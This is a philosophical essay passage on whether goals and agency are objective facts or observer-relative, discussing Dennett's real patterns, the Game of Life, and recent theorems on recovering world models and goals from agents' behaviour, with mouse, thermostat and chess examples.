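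*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

One of Dennett's older examples is a problem for definitions that require an explicit goal. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a designer of chess programs who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to do this. The tendency resulted from everything else the program did.

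Someone who searched the chess program's code for the goal of getting its queen out early would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the designer's remark was false. A defender of the mechanistic definition could answer that the program had some other goal. Suppose it gave itself points for attacking many squares, which bringing the queen out early helps it do. If the rules changed so that queens moved only one square at a time, "it wants to attack many squares" would predict the program's new openings better than "it wants its queen out early". But in an ordinary game, an opponent can use the designer's description to predict the program's play with much less calculation.

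### Getting a world model out of a mouse

Some recent theorems show that a system's behaviour can reveal something about how it works inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out an accurate world model from its policy.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The effects of its actions don't change over time. The agent follows a deterministic policy and receives its goals as instructions, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Goals can also include alternatives. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.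 They don't assume that the agent plans or has beliefs.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, which goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, can return to the middle and try again. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability asks it to make ten attempts to go left, and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. If the two goals require different first moves, the mouse's first move shows which goal it has chosen.

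| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most 8 |

A mouse that always takes the better goal switches when r goes from 7 to 8. It would do this only if its chance of going the right way were between about 0.74 and 0.84, so the experimenter has learned something about the ice just from the mouse's choices. More attempts give a narrower range. An imperfect mouse may switch a little too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

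√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.75 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is about 0.22 for goals of up to 10 steps, 0.06 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000.

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. A mouse that wants to be on the left after one move has to know which choice is more likely to take it there, but not how likely, so we can learn almost nothing about the ice from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needs no world model.

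They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This doesn't settle the argument about Block's machine. A table that gave the best action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of the theorem, so the experimenter could recover the same world model from it as from an agent that planned. Richens and colleagues are clear that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result therefore connects behaviour with information, while the mechanistic definition is about how the system uses that information.

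The recovered model may also be too limited to predict behaviour in a changed environment. An agent can achieve its goals in one environment without knowing which of two correlated variables causes the other. In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI could know everything about its original patients and still be wrong about what would happen if a drug changed their blood pressure.

### A key, a door and a sheet of paper

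Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so they are unlikely to have the same low failure rate everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and goal, any imperfection will break any guarantee of such a rate if the goals can be long enough. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to complete each step is only 37 per cent as likely to complete 100 steps in a row, and less than 1 per cent as likely to complete 500.

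Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it tries to open a particular door. Where the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, they can accurately estimate the transition's probability. Where it does badly, they prove that some false world model would make the same behaviour look competent. An observer then can't tell whether the agent has the wrong idea of its environment or is bad at planning. The same problem arose with Anna, whose choice of tea might show what she likes or how badly she chooses.

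One experiment used a maze with 625 squares. The researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper.

However, the test requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so it can identify an agent's reliable knowledge only in parts of the world that the investigator already understands. The maze was also an easy case, because Lu and colleagues had built the agent to plan with an explicit world model.

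### What a thermostat believes at 20 degrees

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their theorem showed less than that. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version, in which an observer can treat a successful regulator's internal states as beliefs.

A simplified thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The heater and room temperature then cycle forever through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

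The observer finds what the thermostat "believes" in a given state by listing the temperatures that go with that state. When the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, 20 or 21. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 21 degrees, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21. The thermostat switches the heater off, and so then believes that the room is at 20 or 21. This is less precise but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget such details.

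In general, they call a system a good regulator if the system and its environment can enter some set of joint states that all count as good and then never leave it. They prove that a system meets this condition exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The theorem covers deterministic systems and treats beliefs as sets of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities.

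A doorstop passes too. It has only one internal state, so it can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief, roughly that everything is as it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. The theorem therefore can't show that a regulator has a mind, but it does give an investigator a reason to check how much the regulator's internal states vary with what is happening around it. The more they vary, the more there is for the attributed beliefs to explain.

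### Three classes of system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose that some systems can't be agents however they behave. They divide systems into three classes. Systems in the first have no memory and react only to their current input. Those in the second have a memory but always process information by the same rule. In the third, what the system has done changes the rule. They argue that only systems in the third class can be agents, though belonging to it isn't enough.

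One of their reasons is that circumstances can hide a system's capabilities, as when the best poker player at a table loses through bad luck. This is a good objection to judging players by their winnings, but not to judging a whole policy, which includes how the player would have played other cards. Their other reason, that systems with very different mechanisms can behave alike, is closer to Block's. Their proposal also agrees with his verdict on the conversation machine, putting it in the second class because it stores what the judge has typed but always searches its list in the same way.

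The second and third classes are hard to separate because an observer can always redescribe a changing rule as a fixed rule with a larger memory. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, in the third class. But after training, the connections in such a network usually stay the same and only its activity changes, which sounds more like the second class.

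Thermostats also appear in both of the lower classes. That may be reasonable, because the thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees needs a memory. At 20 degrees it leaves the heater on or off, whichever it already was, so the current temperature alone doesn't determine what it does.

The condition for the third class is also easy to meet. The main example that Kagan and colleagues simulate is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity to the voltage it receives. They don't claim it is an agent, but it meets their condition, while a machine that could talk to us about anything for an hour might not.

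## Is a goal a fact about the system or a choice by the observer?

Whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer's choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which outcomes to consider as possible goals, and some of these choices are better than others. Once the observer has made these choices, whether the system has a goal is usually a fact about the system.

Some of Dennett's early writing made goals sound like useful fictions. In a passage that Stich quotes, he said that the success of the intentional stance was "settled pragmatically", without asking whether the object really has beliefs. He later compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett replied with the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest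 sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a chair's centre of gravity, but it is useless for prediction. He thinks we should take abstract objects seriously if they help us describe what happens in the world, as he thinks beliefs and desires do.

### Bars in the noise

Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed every row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so that the rows together form five black squares. It also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random. In one picture, only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and the squares are obvious. In another, half are wrong, and nobody could distinguish the picture from random dots.

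Someone who wants to send an exact copy of a picture can list the colours of all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. Alternatively, they can describe the squares and list the dots that don't fit. If nine dots are wrong, it takes about 10 bits to say where each one is, so the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits. An efficient code can shorten this list a little, and makes more of a difference when there are many exceptions. These are approximately the fewest bits that the exceptions need on average:

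| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The squares are therefore real in five of the pictures, but not in the one where half the dots are wrong, because mentioning the squares there doesn't make the description any shorter than the list.

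By this standard, a pattern can exist even if we can't see it. If somebody converted one of the noisier pictures into a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

### A chess player made of squares

Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stay as it was if exactly two were, and be off otherwise.

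Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider, for example, is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks. No cell moves, but an observer who thinks of the glider as a moving object can predict its position without calculating the state of every cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

Gliders and other such objects can in principle make up a general-purpose computer. A machine that contains such a computer and can also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, by one estimate. If the computer played chess, an observer who knew only the rule for cells could predict its moves perfectly, but only by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could just look for the best move. This prediction might be wrong, since the program might play badly or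 stray cells might break the computer.

Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, and both observers can see all the facts. Dennett thinks the goal of winning is a pattern in the cells, so the observer who sees a chess player trying to win has not found anything beyond them.

### Jones and Brown place their bets

Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones describes a picture as black squares with a third of the dots wrong. Brown has noticed some regularity in the wrong dots, so he uses a more complicated description and expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both can get rich betting on what comes next if each allows for his own errors when choosing the odds. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that his own is much easier to use, so he can place more bets.

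Dennett thinks that two accounts of a person can differ without either being better. Suppose Jones and Brown each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. They usually agree about what she will do, but sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even about whether she will take her own life. Out of 100 predictions, both are right 80 times and both are wrong six times. Each alone is right another seven times, so both have a success rate of 87 per cent. If nothing distinguishes the cases only Jones gets right from those only Brown gets right, neither can use his mistakes to improve his account. Dennett believes there may then be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs and desires.

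Someone who knew both accounts could bet better than either Jones or Brown, by being more confident when the accounts agree and offering even odds when they disagree. But betting better wouldn't show which account was right. Looking closely at Ella just before she acts might reveal what she is about to do, but that means switching to the design stance or the physical stance. Both men had chosen to ignore such details to make prediction easier.

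This goes further than saying that several goals can fit the same behaviour. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different ways. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown sometimes make different bets, whereas converting a temperature between the scales never changes a weather forecast.

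Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. If Ella shoots herself and Jones explains that she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and he then has to invent a reason for that belief, his account is wrong.

### Realists and pragmatists

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this made beliefs and desires depend too much on us. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore say it is mysterious how anyone could "make facts out of stances". Ecology either supports the claim that forests are there to prevent soil erosion or it doesn't, and telling a fairy tale about Father Erosion, who wants to wash the soil away, doesn't change that.

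Dennett can agree about Father Erosion, because the fairy tale doesn't improve anyone's predictions and he doesn't think that taking a stance creates a pattern. The objection is stronger in Ella's case, where he says the choice of pattern is up to the observer. He can still say that how often each account predicts correctly is a fact, but many people would find it hard to accept that there is no further fact about what they themselves want.

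According to Dennett, Fodor would accept beliefs as real only if the same pattern existed more clearly in the brain, the way perfect squares exist in a program before it adds errors to its pictures. Dennett describes a second method of making the pictures, which starts with black dots that are densest around five positions and gradually thin out on either side. A program then repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line and gives them all the majority colour. This produces sharp edges, although the program has no instructions about where to put them. Similarly, natural selection can produce an animal that follows a sensible rule without containing a representation of it, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. Dennett admits that edges made by the second method are more often slightly out of place, which would matter to someone who had to predict exactly where the next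 edge would fall.

Richard Rorty criticised Dennett from the opposite side to realists like Fodor. He wanted to drop the contrast between useful fictions and objective facts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*. On this view, Dennett concedes too much to the realists when he says that the intentional stance works because it describes a real pattern.

Dennett replies that we do sometimes explain success this way. Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a chart of that coast than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrology also has many believers, and some people have got rich by selling it, but nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, a later reply to his critics, Dennett (1993) again declined to follow Rorty, saying that there was still plenty of work to do on less abstract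 questions.

A newer objection is that Dennett's standard can't separate real patterns from unreal ones. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any data can be divided into any pattern plus enough noise. Scientists often find several useful patterns in the same data. For example, the sea's surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies from place to place, and winds and tides cause much smaller differences. McAllister argues that whether a pattern shortens the description of the data depends on what else affected them, and concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

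The picture in which half the dots are wrong supports part of his argument. The program that made it was still printing squares, but the errors hid them completely. Similarly, a mouse on a floor so slippery that it slides at random may still want cheese just as much, but we can't infer what it wants from its position. However, if every pattern is real, calling a goal real no longer distinguishes "wants cheese" from a trivial goal. A more useful question is then how much attributing a goal helps us predict behaviour, and in which conditions.

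### A stick, a wall and a coin

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues take four requirements for agency largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others. They argue that nobody can check any of these requirements without first making a separate decision. The four decisions together make up what they call a reference frame:

| Requirement | What the observer must decide first | Example |
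|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where its boundary lies | A person's stick might count as part of the person |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables to include in the causal model | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks a wall over |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
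| It adapts its behaviour to pursue the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy can still respond differently to different inputs |

Abel and colleagues mention a learning program whose boundary might or might not include its random number generator. Where the boundary is drawn can change what we conclude about a system's goals. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a mouse goes left or right. If the coin is part of the mouse, the mouse's policy is random, so by McGregor and colleagues' theorem no combination of beliefs and a goal specifies it exactly. But if the coin is part of the surroundings and the mouse sees how it lands, the policy is deterministic, and some combination of beliefs and a goal does specify it exactly.

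Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition and proof for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing one are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's work could supply a principle based on how well a frame predicts or explains. If so, the choice is arbitrary only in that the four requirements don't settle it, and some frames would still be unsuitable.

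### This cheese, any cheese or a full stomach

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Besides citing the cases of the board without cheese and the black hole, they argue that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. It might or might not go for cream cheese, or for cheese that it couldn't eat until later. An observer can always add another condition, as when a tennis player wants to win within a certain time. Rajcic and Søgaard think it is very hard in general to tell which version of a goal a system has.

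Experiments can answer many of these questions. If the mouse ignores the cheese after eating its fill of bread, it probably wanted to end its hunger. If the experimenter swaps one piece of cheese for another and the mouse eats the new piece just as eagerly, it probably didn't want the original piece in particular.

A few trials can sometimes identify the right goal among many possible ones. Suppose the cheese has ten features, such as its colour, smell and age, and for each feature, the mouse either insists on it or doesn't care about it. The mouse could then have any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, goals. If it chose reliably, ten trials could identify the right one, because each trial could test one feature by offering a piece that lacked only that feature.

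The experimenter still has to think of the right features. Some distinctions could also never show up in a mouse's behaviour, and the one between wanting cheese and wanting the legal rights to it may be among them. If so, the question of which one a mouse wants probably has no answer, but that is no reason to doubt that this mouse prefers cheese to bread.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument concerns agents that respond to each other. They imagine two mice that can both smell some cheese and see each other's decisions, but must move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from it doesn't work. Even if the mice take turns, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This depends on what the rival thinks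 the first mouse will conclude, and so on. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they require assumptions about how the mice reason, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to measure goals in a market or a group of AI agents. But a quantity can be objective even if nobody can calculate it, like the result of a chess position under perfect play.

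But the other agents do affect the score. Suppose there is food at both ends of a corridor, and mouse A eats only if it goes to the end that mouse B doesn't choose. Mouse A always goes right, without seeing what B does. If B always goes left, A eats every time and gets the maximum MEG for eating, 0.69. If B tosses a coin, A eats half the time whatever it does, so the same policy scores 0. Both scores are correct, but an investigator who reports one should say what B was doing.

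### A passenger on a train

Rajcic and Søgaard say that measuring goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. But a relation can be an objective fact. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Speed depends on the frame, but everyone who measures carefully in the same frame will get the same answer.

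Two investigators who agree on the board, the mouse's options and the outcomes that matter will also get the same MEG value, 0.19, for the mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten. Fodor and Lepore accept a similar point, although they reject Dennett's view. Suppose that when Smith says "John believes it's raining", he means that John is in the state that would normally make Smith say it was raining. The claim refers to Smith, but at first sight it is still a fact whether John is in that state.

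The comparison with speed isn't perfect. We can convert a speed from one frame to the other by adding or subtracting 30, so we lose no information by choosing either. But no such rule converts a mouse's score for getting cheese into its score for reaching the left-hand square.

Some frames are also better than others. The robot that fetches whichever ball it is asked for scores 0 or 0.69, depending on whether the investigator records the request. Each score is correct in its own frame, but only the frame that includes the request helps predict what the robot will fetch. Even in physics, some frames make explanations more complicated. To someone on a roundabout, a freely rolling ball seems to curve, and explaining its path requires extra forces.

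Millhouse (2021) suggests judging an interpretation of a physical system by whether a short program could compute it. A fairly short program could read chess moves off the computer in the Game of Life, because the same arrangement of cells always stands for the same move. A program that found a chess game in the ripples on a pond would need the moves written into it. A standard like this rules out many contrived interpretations but can leave several good ones. For example, a pest controller may need to know only that a mouse will go for cheese in a trap, while a vet wants to know whether it is hungry, so they can describe its goal differently without disagreeing about the mouse.

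Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. This is good advice, and researchers can follow it without giving up objectivity.

### Evidence of an agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a more realist version of Dennett's view. He thinks Dennett's definition makes agency seem largely "in the eye of the beholder". For List, the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system one, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

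List compares agency to gravity. We have reason to believe in gravity because our best explanations of how things move assume it exists. If we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a similar reason to believe that it really is one.

List and Dennett could therefore disagree about Peacocke's remote-controlled body. List could say that its behaviour was good evidence of a desire for the sandwich until somebody discovered the table of responses.

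List also explains how an intention can be a cause. A voter's intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm if he would also have raised it in similar circumstances where he had that intention, and wouldn't have raised it without the intention. The exact state of his neurons is a worse explanation, because he would still have voted "yes" if a few of them had been different. An AI system would meet the same standard if its goals sometimes explained its behaviour better than the details of its algorithm did.

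However, we often use explanations without believing everything in them. Economists may assume that traders are perfectly rational and have perfect information, but they don't conclude that such traders exist. *The explanatory dispensability of idealizations* (2016) discusses this problem for a similar argument, that we should believe in numbers because science needs them to explain things.

List's argument is therefore strongest when no other explanation works. But an explanation may be indispensable to one person and not to another. Dennett's chess player needed the intentional stance in 1971, but someone with a copy of the program and a faster computer would not have. If we need to mention a goal only because we can't follow the code, that need is more a sign of our own limits than a fact about the program. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the goal also explains what many different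 moves have in common, the kind of pattern that Dennett's Martians missed on Wall Street.
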